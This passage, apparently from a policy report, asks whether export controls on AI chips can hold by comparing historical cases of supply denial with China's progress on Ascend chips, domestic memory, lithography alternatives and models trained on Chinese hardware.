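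Germany had several other ways to get usable nitrogen. The largest source was ammonia, which coke makers recovered as a by-product of heating coal. An estimate from the 1913 figures in *Nitrogen* (Jones, 1920) puts the nitrogen in this ammonia at about 125,000 tons, compared with roughly 155,000 tons in the nitrate that Germany bought from Chile. Chemists had also developed three ways of capturing nitrogen from the air. The arc process used powerful electric discharges, the cyanamide process used a compound made from coal and lime, and the Haber-Bosch process combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia.

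These processes already existed when the blockade began. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) traces them to fears that the Chilean deposits would run out and to resentment of Chile's monopoly. The arc process suited Germany poorly because it needed very cheap electricity, which Norway had from its waterfalls. The German chemical company BASF had already withdrawn from a Norwegian arc venture in 1911. The cyanamide process was in use in Germany, but on a small scale. By Travis's figures, the country made about 30,000 tons of cyanamide a year in 1914, which contained only about a twentieth as much nitrogen as the Chilean imports. Cyanamide production rose more than twentyfold by the end of the war.

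BASF had opened its first Haber-Bosch plant in 1913 to make ammonia for fertiliser. Explosives required nitric acid, so the company had to add a step to convert the ammonia, which chemists already knew how to do in principle. It was doing this on a large scale by May 1915. A much bigger second plant, at Leuna, started production in April 1917. The first substantial supplies thus took months to arrive, and the largest plant took more than two years. Existing stocks helped Germany through the first months. *Nitrate Production in Latin America* repeats a common judgement that without synthetic nitrogen, a shortage of munitions would have cost Germany the war by 1915.

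The German army got its explosives, but much of the nitrate shortage fell on farmers, and civilians went hungry. According to Jones, about two-thirds of Chilean nitrate had gone directly into fertiliser, so this was the obvious use to cut. In *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (2025), Broadberry and Harrison report that German food production fell during the war by three to five times as much as food imports did. They blame the government's mobilisation, which took men and horses from the farms and diverted nitrates and machinery to war industries.

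Britain did not hold a cut set, as defined in the previous section. The coke ovens, the cyanamide plants and the Haber-Bosch plants all used coal, but Germany mined its own.

### German ball bearings in 1943

In the Second World War, Allied planners tried to stop German war production by attacking its supply of ball bearings, which reduce friction in engines, vehicles and machine tools. Factories around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. American bombers attacked them on 17 August 1943, and by September the town's production had fallen to 35% of its earlier level, which cut the national supply by about a third. A second big raid on 14 October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

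The German government used the pause to repair the factories and move production elsewhere. The raids had damaged buildings much more than machines, so recovery was faster than the photographs suggested. Manufacturers also had large stocks, and Sweden continued to sell Germany bearings. Engineers found that in many products a plain bearing, a simple sleeve with no balls in it, worked just as well. Ball bearing production took about a year to recover, returning to its former level only in the autumn of 1944, but Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, cites the American bombing survey's conclusion that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production.

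This is Olson's best case, though it is easy to read too much into it. Harrison points out that nobody has modeled the whole German war economy to estimate what it would have produced without the raids. German armaments production more than tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, while the bombing grew heavier, so bombing can at most have kept production from rising faster. German sources estimated that up to half of the potential output of Messerschmitt fighters was lost between the summer of 1943 and early 1944 because factories had to be rebuilt or dispersed to protect them. The dispersed plants also depended more on railways, so they were more exposed when the Allies began to bomb the rail network.

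A British study gives a rough idea of how the losses from bombing were divided between war production and civilian uses. It compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that were almost unharmed, from April 1943 to June 1944. Total output was 13.7% lower in the bombed towns than in the others, but war production was only 6% lower. The authorities protected the uses they cared about most and let civilians bear the rest of the losses.

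### German oil in 1944

Oil turned out differently. Germany had very little of its own and before the war had built an industry that made fuel from coal. By 1944 this industry supplied nearly all the country's aviation fuel. Sustained attacks on the plants began in May, and their production fell from more than 300,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

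The Germans responded much as they had at Schweinfurt. They put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing the plants, dispersing them and building new ones underground. Leuna, the former nitrogen works, had become the largest of the fuel plants, and its workers got it partly running again about ten days after the first raid. But this time the bombers kept returning. They attacked Leuna 22 times, and the plant averaged 9% of its capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Fuel stocks were practically gone within six months. The air force cut pilot training, and the army's plans for its December 1944 attack in the Ardennes relied on capturing Allied fuel.

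Olson gave oil as an example of substitution reaching its limit, according to the VoxEU column. Germany was already substituting synthetic fuel for imported oil and had no second substitute ready. Harrison says in his 2020 paper that oil is arguably not an exception to Olson's theory. Fuel was scarce before the raids, so Germany had already given up most of the unimportant uses of it, and the remaining uses were valuable. On this account the theory explains both outcomes, but it is not much help to a planner who has to guess in advance how many unimportant uses are left.

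Historians also disagree about how much the oil raids achieved. Harrison writes that the raids were too infrequent to stop the plants from recovering, but this is hard to reconcile with the record of Leuna. The British investigators gave more weight to the bombing of the railways, which prevented Germany from moving the fuel it still had. They found that rail traffic collapsed from August 1944 in the 23 railway districts that the Allies attacked, but held up in the others. Every substitute that factories found for one another's products depended on trains for delivery, and nothing could replace the railways on that scale.

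### Uranium enrichment

For decades, governments have restricted exports of designs, equipment and special materials to keep other countries from enriching uranium. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for weapons. The gas centrifuge, which the Manhattan Project dropped from its main programme, later became the usual method.

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that export controls no longer work, based on the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. He thinks nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge of the kind engineers developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. He attributes this to states becoming more capable while the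 technology needed for nuclear weapons has "remained static".

In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that technology was once a real barrier to making nuclear weapons, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. American control policy dates from the 1950s, so on his account the barrier lasted roughly two or three decades, which is a long time by the standards of chip controls. He thinks governments should now pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, since most of the countries that could make them have chosen not to.

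He also concedes that some states struggle to run any research programme. He says weak domestic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, treats these internal obstacles as central. He notes that far more countries could build nuclear weapons than have done so. He argues that a country with access to a technology must still put it to use, fit it into a larger programme and cope with other governments' efforts to stop it. Much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice rather than from plans.

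Montgomery's main evidence is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that Khan slowed some of his customers down, although the usual account is that he made proliferation much easier. They received incomplete plans and second-hand or broken parts for a poor design, and they had little of the experience needed to make it work. Libya never got a working programme, and Iran made slow progress. Because the customers all used similar parts, intelligence services also learned what to look for. British and American agencies had penetrated the network by 2000 and intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003.

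Some of this evidence supports Kemp. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler machines by themselves. If so, outside help was unnecessary and could even be a hindrance, which is a reason to doubt that export controls are decisive. Kemp and Montgomery disagree less about whether the knowledge is available than about how many states can use it. China's engineers, for example, have a very different record from Libya's. Kemp's view seems the better guide for a government with competent engineers and a strong motive, while Montgomery's applies more to governments that lack one or the other.

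His account of the network also suggests that controls can be useful even when they don't stop anyone, because buyers who have to use a few illicit suppliers leave evidence of what they are doing. A country that makes everything at home leaves less evidence, so a control that drives it to do so can reduce what other governments know.

### Intel processors and the Chinese supercomputers

The closest precedent for today's chip controls dates from 2015. China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, used Intel processors, and its operators planned to upgrade it with newer ones. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, saying it believed their machines were contributing to work on nuclear weapons. The US government also refused Intel a licence to supply the chips for the upgrade.

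Sixteen months later China had a new record supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, built with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. It reached 93 petaflops on the test that decides the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, compared with 34 for Tianhe-2. (A petaflop is a million billion operations per second.) It cost about 1.8 billion yuan, or about $270 million. Critics of export controls have cited it ever since.

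The sixteen months are misleading, however, because Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway family of processors since the 2000s, and a smaller supercomputer had run on an earlier version in 2011. TaihuLight shows that China had an alternative nearly ready in February 2015. Tianhe-2, the machine that the United States had targeted, was due for an upgrade in 2015, but the improved version did not appear in the ranking until June 2018, with Chinese accelerators working alongside its old Intel processors.

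The new machine was also less capable than its rank suggested. The TOP500 test mainly measures arithmetic speed and puts little demand on memory. On another test, which moves a lot of data and so more closely resembles many scientific programs, TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops, while the older Tianhe-2 reached 0.58. TaihuLight's processors matched foreign ones in arithmetic speed but received data more slowly. That weakness would be serious in AI, where chips depend on high-bandwidth memory.

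The 2015 measure also did not restrict what China needed to make its own processors. It denied finished chips to four institutions, but Chinese designers could still buy foreign design software, and Chinese chip factories could still buy foreign machines. In 2021 the United States tried to close part of this gap by adding the Shanghai centre that had designed the Sunway processor, and the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, to its restricted list. This came too late to prevent at least one more generation. A successor was already running, and a Chinese team used it to win that year's Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for work on supercomputers.

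### Which cases people remember

Germany was the target in three of these five cases, which reflects what Broadberry and Harrison call a "Germany bias" in research on economic warfare. After both world wars the victors investigated how they had beaten Germany, and later scholars relied on their records. Germany was a rich industrial country with excellent chemists and engineers, so its experience probably exaggerates how well an average country could adapt, though it may be a fair comparison for China.

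A second bias is that historians write more about countries that invented a substitute for an essential supply than about countries that went without, because invention makes a better story. Suppose, for illustration, that denied countries find a good substitute in 30 cases out of 100, and that historians write about 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Readers would then find 24 successes and 7 failures, and would conclude that substitution works 77% of the time.

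Countries do not always find a workable substitute for a key input. American submarines cut Japan off from most of its overseas supplies during the Second World War. According to Harrison, the American survey judged that the blockade alone would have halved Japanese war production by August 1945. Alternative technologies can also disappoint in peacetime. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* recounts how the United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on its own method of enriching uranium with lasers before a company abandoned the programme in 1999. Any list of routes to enriched uranium made in the 1980s would have included lasers.

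Kemp's evidence has a similar problem, because he studied countries that had centrifuge programmes. If export controls persuaded other governments that a programme was not worth starting, his cases leave out those governments and his evidence misses that effect of the controls.

But the selection of cases can also favour the controls. Broadberry and Harrison note that a country that expects to lose a supply may stockpile or look for substitutes beforehand, so part of the burden comes before the denial and is easy to miss. More importantly, even an accurate success rate would not settle the matter. The best-known large survey of sanctions counted full or partial success in about a third of 174 cases, but it measured whether sanctions changed a government's policy, not whether they kept that government from obtaining a technology.

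A better use of the cases is to identify what the fast substitutions had in common and then check whether a new case shares those features.

### What made substitution fast

Four conditions recur in the cases where countries coped with the denial: engineers had already developed a replacement, the country had stocks to use in the meantime, it had unimportant uses it could give up, and its goal stayed the same while it caught up.

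| Case | Replacement developed beforehand | Stocks | Unimportant uses to cut | Goal stood still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrates | Yes, several | Some months' supply | Few; fertiliser was the main one, at a high price | Mostly, though demand for explosives grew |
| Ball bearings | Yes, plain bearings | Large | Many | Yes |
| Oil | Already in use | Gone in six months | Few left | Yes, but bombers kept returning |
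| Centrifuges | Yes, a 1960s design | Of little help | Not relevant | Yes |
| Supercomputers | Yes, Sunway | Existing Intel machines | Not central | For a record, yes; for keeping up, no |

Having already developed a replacement matters most. Every country in the table that succeeded quickly had one, though the nitrate case shows that even an existing technology can be slow to expand. For frontier AI chips, meaning those good enough for the leading models, China met this condition only in part. It had its own AI processors before the controls tightened, but no working substitute for EUV machines.

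Stocks of chips last longer than stocks of fuel because using a chip does not consume it. But they become less valuable relative to a leader that keeps adding compute. If a developer has as many chips as the leader when its supply stops, and the leader's compute doubles every six months, the developer will have a quarter of the leader's compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. If their algorithms are equally good, the developer falls another month behind every month. A stockpile can still be enough to reach a fixed level of capability, especially if the developer trains for longer.

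A government short of computing power would also have plenty of uses to cut. If inference takes 80 to 90% of AI computing, as Nvidia once estimated, moving all of it to training would give the country five to ten times as much training compute. A leader whose compute doubled every six months would take 14 to 20 months to grow by the same factor. This is the most that such a shift could achieve, because it assumes that chips in scattered data centres could work together on training. The shift would also leave companies with no computing power to serve their customers, and it could be made only once. Germany had already given up the fuel uses it could easily spare by 1944, so it had few easy savings left when its supply fell.

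Chips most clearly fail the condition that the goal stay fixed. Centrifuge controls weakened because a 1960s design remained good enough while the states that wanted it became more capable. A plain bearing only had to carry the same load as the ball bearing it replaced. But a chip maker that takes five years to match today's best foreign chip will still be behind, because foreign chips will have improved. A government that wants only a particular dangerous capability may still have a fixed target, and in that case Kemp's history is an uncomfortable precedent for people who rely on controls.

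Scale also weakens the supercomputer precedent. TaihuLight was a single state-funded machine that needed about 41,000 processors. DeepSeek's planned Huawei cluster alone would need about four times as many chips, and a country that wants to keep up in AI has to supply many companies with new chips every year.

Substitution also requires that the substitute's own inputs remain available, a condition that does not depend on the denied country's preparations. Germany could replace Chilean nitrate because its substitutes relied on German coal, and China could build TaihuLight because the United States was not yet trying to deny its designers the tools they needed. A substitute for a frontier chip, however, needs some of the same scarce inputs as the chip it replaces, such as advanced memory. Broadberry and Harrison describe how Germany, Italy and Japan became more vulnerable by cutting their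 imports before the Second World War. They replaced whatever was easy to replace, which left the imports they could not produce at any price, so a small further loss did more damage than before.

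## Alternative chips, chipmaking tools and computing arrangements

Developers already train leading models on chips from Nvidia's competitors, so they can do without Nvidia. But those competitors depend on the same foundries, memory makers and lithography machines, which are much harder to do without.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google has designed its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), since the mid-2010s. A neural network's computation consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A TPU does this in a grid of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours, so the chip can read a number from memory once and use it many times. A TPU uses more of its area for multiplication than Nvidia's graphics processors do, but it can run a narrower range of programs.

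TPUs are the most mature alternative to Nvidia's chips. Google trains its Gemini models on them, and in October 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, agreed to use up to a million of them. Amazon's equivalent, Trainium, is newer, but by late 2025 Amazon had connected nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic's use.

Both companies still rely on the rest of Nvidia's supply chain. TSMC makes their processors, using EUV machines for the recent generations, and their high-bandwidth memory comes from the same few suppliers as Nvidia's. Google's Ironwood chip, from 2025, carries 192 gigabytes of that memory, compared with 80 in Nvidia's H100. American export rules set performance limits that apply whoever designs the chip, so they cover TPUs as well. The two companies' chips would matter a great deal if a government controlled only Nvidia's sales.

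### Keeping memory on the processor

Some designers avoid high-bandwidth memory by storing a model's weights on the processor itself. Cerebras, an American company, makes each processor from a whole silicon disc instead of cutting the disc into dozens of chips. Its third-generation processor holds 44 gigabytes and can read them several thousand times faster than an H100 reads its external memory. Groq, another American company, spread a model over many small chips with 230 megabytes each. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip on a 14-nanometre process, so it needed neither TSMC nor EUV nor high-bandwidth memory.

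The drawback is limited memory capacity. LongCat 2.0, a Chinese model discussed below, has 1.6 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill nine Ironwood chips, 37 Cerebras discs or about 7,000 of Groq's first chips. Training takes several times more memory because the developer has to store additional numbers for every weight. Cerebras therefore keeps the weights in ordinary memory outside the processor and sends them in layer by layer.

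The approach is commercially proven for inference. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, and OpenAI ordered a large amount of Cerebras capacity a month later. It could also suit a country with older factories. The memory cells on processors have hardly shrunk in recent chip generations, so an older process is less of a disadvantage for memory than for arithmetic. But such a country would use far more silicon for each model it serves, and China's advanced production lines are already full.

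### Huawei's Ascend chips

The Ascend line is China's most important alternative. Its 910C combines two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) in one package with high-bandwidth memory. Speeds reported in *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), an engineering paper on training with these chips, imply a peak of about 350 trillion operations per second for each die, or 700 trillion for the chip. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, reaches about 2,250 trillion in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

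Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 910C chips with optical cables. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that this system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack and drew about four times the electricity. Electricity is relatively plentiful in China, so the extra power use is manageable. Chip supply is a bigger problem, because the system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's and Huawei cannot make enough. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters of a year but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

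Calling these chips "domestic" can also be misleading. In 2025, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of the 910C. Huawei had obtained the TSMC dies through intermediaries. Training a model on 910C chips shows that Huawei's design and software work, but it may have relied on leakage as well as bypass.

### Fine patterns from older machines

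SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's newer processors, has no EUV machines. The finest repeating pattern that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure is

half-pitch = *k*₁ × λ / NA.

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor *k*₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for such a pattern. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the silicon, which raises NA to 1.35. Their smallest possible half-pitch is therefore about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres and has an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres.

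Engineers can get below the DUV limit by using one pattern to make a finer one. They print a set of lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and remove the lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. One round reduces 36 nanometres to 18, and a second reduces 18 to 9, about as fine as EUV. But every round needs extra coating and etching, and further exposures to cut the walls into useful shapes. Each step takes time on scarce machines and can introduce defects or push one layer out of line with the next.

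SMIC has improved on the 7-nanometre chips it first made this way. In late 2025 TechInsights examined a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process and found it denser than those chips but clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre chips of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC started making its 5-nanometre chips in volume in 2020.

A phone processor is also an easier product than an AI chip, because it is small. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies, or yield, is roughly

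yield = e^(−*AD*),

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone die of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90%, and an AI die of 6.6 square centimetres, about the size of one in the 910C, has a yield of 52%. With 0.3 defects, the phone die still yields 74% but the AI die only 14%. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its AI chips to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year before. Designers can also switch off faulty parts of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip, so real yields depend on what a buyer will accept.

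This route avoids EUV but still depends on foreign lithography, because SMIC's best DUV machines come from ASML. SMIC was testing a Chinese-made DUV machine in 2025. Until such machines work reliably in volume production, SMIC depends on imported ones and the parts to maintain them.

### Domestic memory

Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by grinding memory chips thin, making thousands of vertical connections through each, and bonding eight or more into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer in a stack of twelve has a 99% chance of surviving, about 89% of stacks work, but if the chance is 95%, about 54% do.

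Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese memory maker was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume in November 2026. Huawei sells chips with high-bandwidth memory under its own brand but has not said who makes the memory, so outsiders can't tell whether it comes from a domestic supply that could grow, a small pilot line or a stock of foreign parts.

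Developers are adapting their models to the shortage. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image model trained and served entirely on Ascend chips, and reports that the memory on each chip limited the training set-up. The Chinese AI company MiniMax redesigned its M4 model to store a quarter as much data for each token (a word or piece of a word) as its predecessor, and moved most of this data to ordinary solid-state drives. 吕 (2026), in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*, relays MiniMax's claim that the changes made the model four to eight times faster, depending on the stage of its work. Software can thus replace some of the memory, although only for inference in this case. MiniMax's founder still named the shortage of computing power as the biggest constraint on M4 and gave the model 50 points out of 100, according to 정 (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*.

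### How many chips China can make

The investment bank UBS estimates that shipments of Chinese AI chips were about 1.7 million in 2025 and will exceed 10 million in 2030, according to 硬件小课堂 (2026), in *国产大模型配国产芯片，会不会成未来AI发展主流？*. The number of chips shipped would therefore grow by about 43% a year, and their computing power would grow faster because each generation is better than the last.

Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) quotes a fund manager on market expectations for Huawei's 950 and 960 chips. Investors think that monthly capacity, now in the tens of thousands, might pass 100,000 and perhaps reach several times that number. These expectations helped drive up share prices, but they are forecasts, and Huawei's own admission of a shortage is better evidence of current capacity.

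A rough calculation suggests that a lack of advanced machines, rather than of total capacity, limits SMIC's output of AI chips. A standard 300-millimetre disc holds about 80 dies the size of those in the 910C. If half of them work and each chip takes two, one disc yields 20 chips, and 10 million chips a year require about 42,000 discs a month. That is only about 8% of SMIC's total capacity in September 2026, which was equivalent to about 500,000 such discs a month, based on a figure in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). But most of that capacity is for older, coarser chips, and SMIC cannot convert those lines without more advanced machines. An analyst whom Tao quotes in the Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, also names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

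Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' forecast that the Chinese designers Cambricon and Huawei will gain most from the shift away from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. But market share is a limited measure of supply. Chinese chips could reach a 90% share simply because foreign ones stopped arriving, even if Chinese developers had less computing power than before.

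### Models trained on Chinese chips

For years Chinese companies used domestic chips mainly for inference, because a large training run lasts for weeks and one failure can stop every chip in it. Chinese developers have now completed several large training runs on domestic chips.

China Telecom, a state-owned operator, gives the most detail. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), its Xingchen AGI Lab describes training a model with 285 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) identifies the released model as Xing4.1-Preview. It is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights to process each token, here about 17 billion.

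The engineers designed the model around the chip's weaknesses. The 910C is strong at multiplying large tables of numbers but weaker at other operations and at moving data to and from memory. They therefore replaced a planned 60-layer network with one of 45 wider layers, which put more of the work into multiplication and raised training speed by about 10%. They also found that delays in the ordinary processors that assign work were slowing the AI chips. Reserving some of those processors for training gained 1–2% on a cluster of 512 chips and 5–10% on the full 8,192. Such problems may not appear until a cluster is very large, which is one reason success on a few hundred chips is weak evidence about tens of thousands.

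*HyperParallel-FSDP* describes a test that trained a model with 505 billion weights on 384 of the 910C chips and used 19.1% of their theoretical peak performance. The chips spent 31.4% of the time waiting for data from one another. At that speed, 8,192 chips running for 100 days would perform about 10²⁵ operations. The test measured only 21 training steps and had no comparable run on other hardware. A well-tuned production run may do better.

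Inference software is further along. 吕 reports that DeepSeek's engineers got one important operation to run at about 98.5% of peak on the newer Ascend 950, though a single operation is much easier to tune than a whole training run.

China Telecom's model does well against other Chinese models. In November 2026 it tied for third place on agent tasks in SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark suite, with 96.2 points against the leaders' 96.6 (云, 2026, *国芯训国模，真交卷了*). It also came third in coding. The two leaders on agent tasks were DeepSeek and Zhipu models with the "Flash" label, which developers usually give to smaller and cheaper models. These results don't show how China Telecom's model compares with the best American models.

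#### LongCat 2.0

Meituan, a food-delivery company, has carried out the largest training run on Chinese chips for which the main figures are public. *LongCat-2.0*, the model's technical description, reports that the model has 1.6 trillion weights, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens of text. It describes the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large groups of specialised AI chips.

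The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* cites a company statement for its figure of 50,000 domestic chips. But xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says that Meituan never officially gave a number or named the chip, that reports range up to 60,000, and that outsiders inferred the Ascend 910C from technical clues. About 50,000 is a reasonable estimate, but the make of the chip is less certain.

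A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active weight and each token. For LongCat 2.0 that comes to

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

which is roughly the scale of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI, an American company, used about 50 times as much to train Grok 4 in 2025. LongCat was therefore about three years behind the frontier in training compute when Meituan finished it in June 2026.

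Its performance was much closer. The table gives scores from Meituan's description.

| Test | LongCat 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | 70.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 59.5 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 79.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.9 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.4 |

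Meituan tested LongCat itself and measured Claude Opus 4.8's GPQA-diamond score, but it took the American models' other scores from their developers, who may have used different settings. American companies had also released stronger models by December 2026. Even so, the scores suggest that a developer with Chinese chips can come within months of the frontier on some practical tasks. Better methods and data, rather than hardware, must account for most of that, since LongCat used so little compute by current standards.

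The switch to Chinese chips required more chip time. Meituan says that LongCat's training took "millions of accelerator-days". DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, which it trained on Nvidia's H800 chips in 2024, imply that H800s would have needed about 340,000 chip-days to perform 10²⁵ operations. If "millions" means at least two million, Meituan used about six times as many. The ratio is uncertain, because DeepSeek used lower-precision arithmetic, which saves time, and Meituan may count each half of a two-part chip separately. But it gives a rough idea of the extra chip time required, which the critic's fourth premise leaves open. A rich company can afford that much if it can get the chips.

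#### ByteDance's Seed-OSS

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has disclosed that it pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips but has not said which ones. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The main model in the series has 36 billion weights and learned from 12 trillion tokens, which implies that pretraining took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of LongCat's total.

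ByteDance released the model in 2025 and treats it as preparation for larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese chips. According to 吕, its managers see a clear gap with OpenAI and Anthropic in research understanding, engineering and resources. 吕 also reports that leading foreign laboratories may pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, more than five times LongCat's figure. 硬件小课堂 notes that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has begun training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips.

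These runs clearly show that Chinese companies can train large, useful models on chips designed in China. Keeping up with the frontier would take many more chips. In November 2026 China Mobile, another state-owned operator, invited bids for 52,160 AI chips to cover its needs into 2027, according to 吕. The purchase would be about as large as the single cluster that Meituan is thought to have used.

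### How lithography narrowed to one supplier

In the 1990s, EUV was one of several methods that chipmakers were considering to replace ordinary optical lithography, and the others relied on quite different physics.

X-rays have a wavelength of about a nanometre, short enough to print any circuit. But engineers had no practical lens or mirror to shrink an X-ray image, so the mask (the stencil that carries the pattern) had to be as fine as the circuit. It also had to sit a few thousandths of a millimetre from the silicon. The best X-ray sources were large ring-shaped particle accelerators.

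Bell Labs worked on projecting the pattern with electrons, as did IBM together with the Japanese company Nikon. Electrons can draw extremely fine lines, but they repel one another, so the stronger beam needed to print faster also blurs the image. A European group led by Siemens tried ions (electrically charged atoms), but it had the same problem, and its masks were fragile.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 2% (0.7¹¹) is left after eleven reflections. Engineers therefore needed an extremely powerful light source, and this problem alone delayed the technology for years.

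EUV won partly through money and politics. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers began paying for EUV research at three American national laboratories. The US government let ASML join the effort but kept out its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, which later gave up their own EUV programmes. Around 2000 an industry consortium, International SEMATECH, narrowed the candidates to EUV and electron projection, and the industry then dropped electron projection. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and paid for part of its research. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV around 2019, roughly a decade later than planned. Until then they relied on water-filled DUV machines and repeated patterning.

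The four methods were fairly independent, since a failure in X-ray masks gave little reason to doubt EUV light sources. The industry still ended up with one supplier, because it could not afford to finish more than one method. Several promising methods in the laboratory therefore do not guarantee several suppliers later. But the losing methods failed on cost and speed in a market that had a better option, and a country that cannot buy the better machine might accept a slow and expensive one.

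### China's prototype and the revivals

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

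ASML's history is a reason for caution about those dates. American laboratories printed full-size images with an EUV research machine in 2001, about 18 years before volume production. China should need less time, because it knows which approach works and can hire people who have done it. But the light source is only one of the hard parts. A production machine also needs mirrors smooth to a fraction of a nanometre, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss, and must print more than a hundred discs an hour with few interruptions.

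Substrate, an American start-up, is also reviving X-ray lithography. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised $100 million to build a lithography machine with a compact particle accelerator as its X-ray source. It has shown printed test patterns comparable with those of the best EUV machines and wants to run its own factories from about 2028. Printing test patterns is much easier than production, where a machine has to align dozens of layers accurately on thousands of wafers. If Substrate succeeded, chipmakers would no longer depend on ASML, but China would not gain a way around American controls, because the new supplier would be in the United States.

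A nanoimprint machine forms the pattern by pressing a template into liquid resin, so it needs no light source or lens for that step. It then hardens the resin with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. Canon began selling such a machine in 2023 and says it can print 14-nanometre lines, fine enough for a 5-nanometre process. Canon sent one to a research institute in Texas in 2024. The machine costs far less than an EUV machine and uses much less power.

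Nanoimprint presses a template directly onto the chip's surface, so a speck of dust can damage the template, which then repeats the same fault on every chip. Aligning successive layers is also difficult. Memory chips tolerate faults better than processors because they contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones. A Chinese company, Prinano, delivered its own nanoimprint machine to a customer in 2025 and advertises lines finer than 10 nanometres, but mainly for memory and similar products. That could help China, which is short of advanced memory. Nanoimprint remains unproven for making large AI processors.

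### Optical and brain-inspired chips

Optical processors calculate with light. They encode numbers in the brightness of light beams, which perform multiplications with very little heat as they pass through a circuit and combine. In 2025, the American company Lightmatter described in Nature a processor that ran standard image and language models with nearly the accuracy of ordinary electronics. It reached about 65 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of what an H100 can do. It also needed electronic chips to store the numbers and convert them to light and back. Optical links between ordinary chips are much closer to wide use than optical processors.

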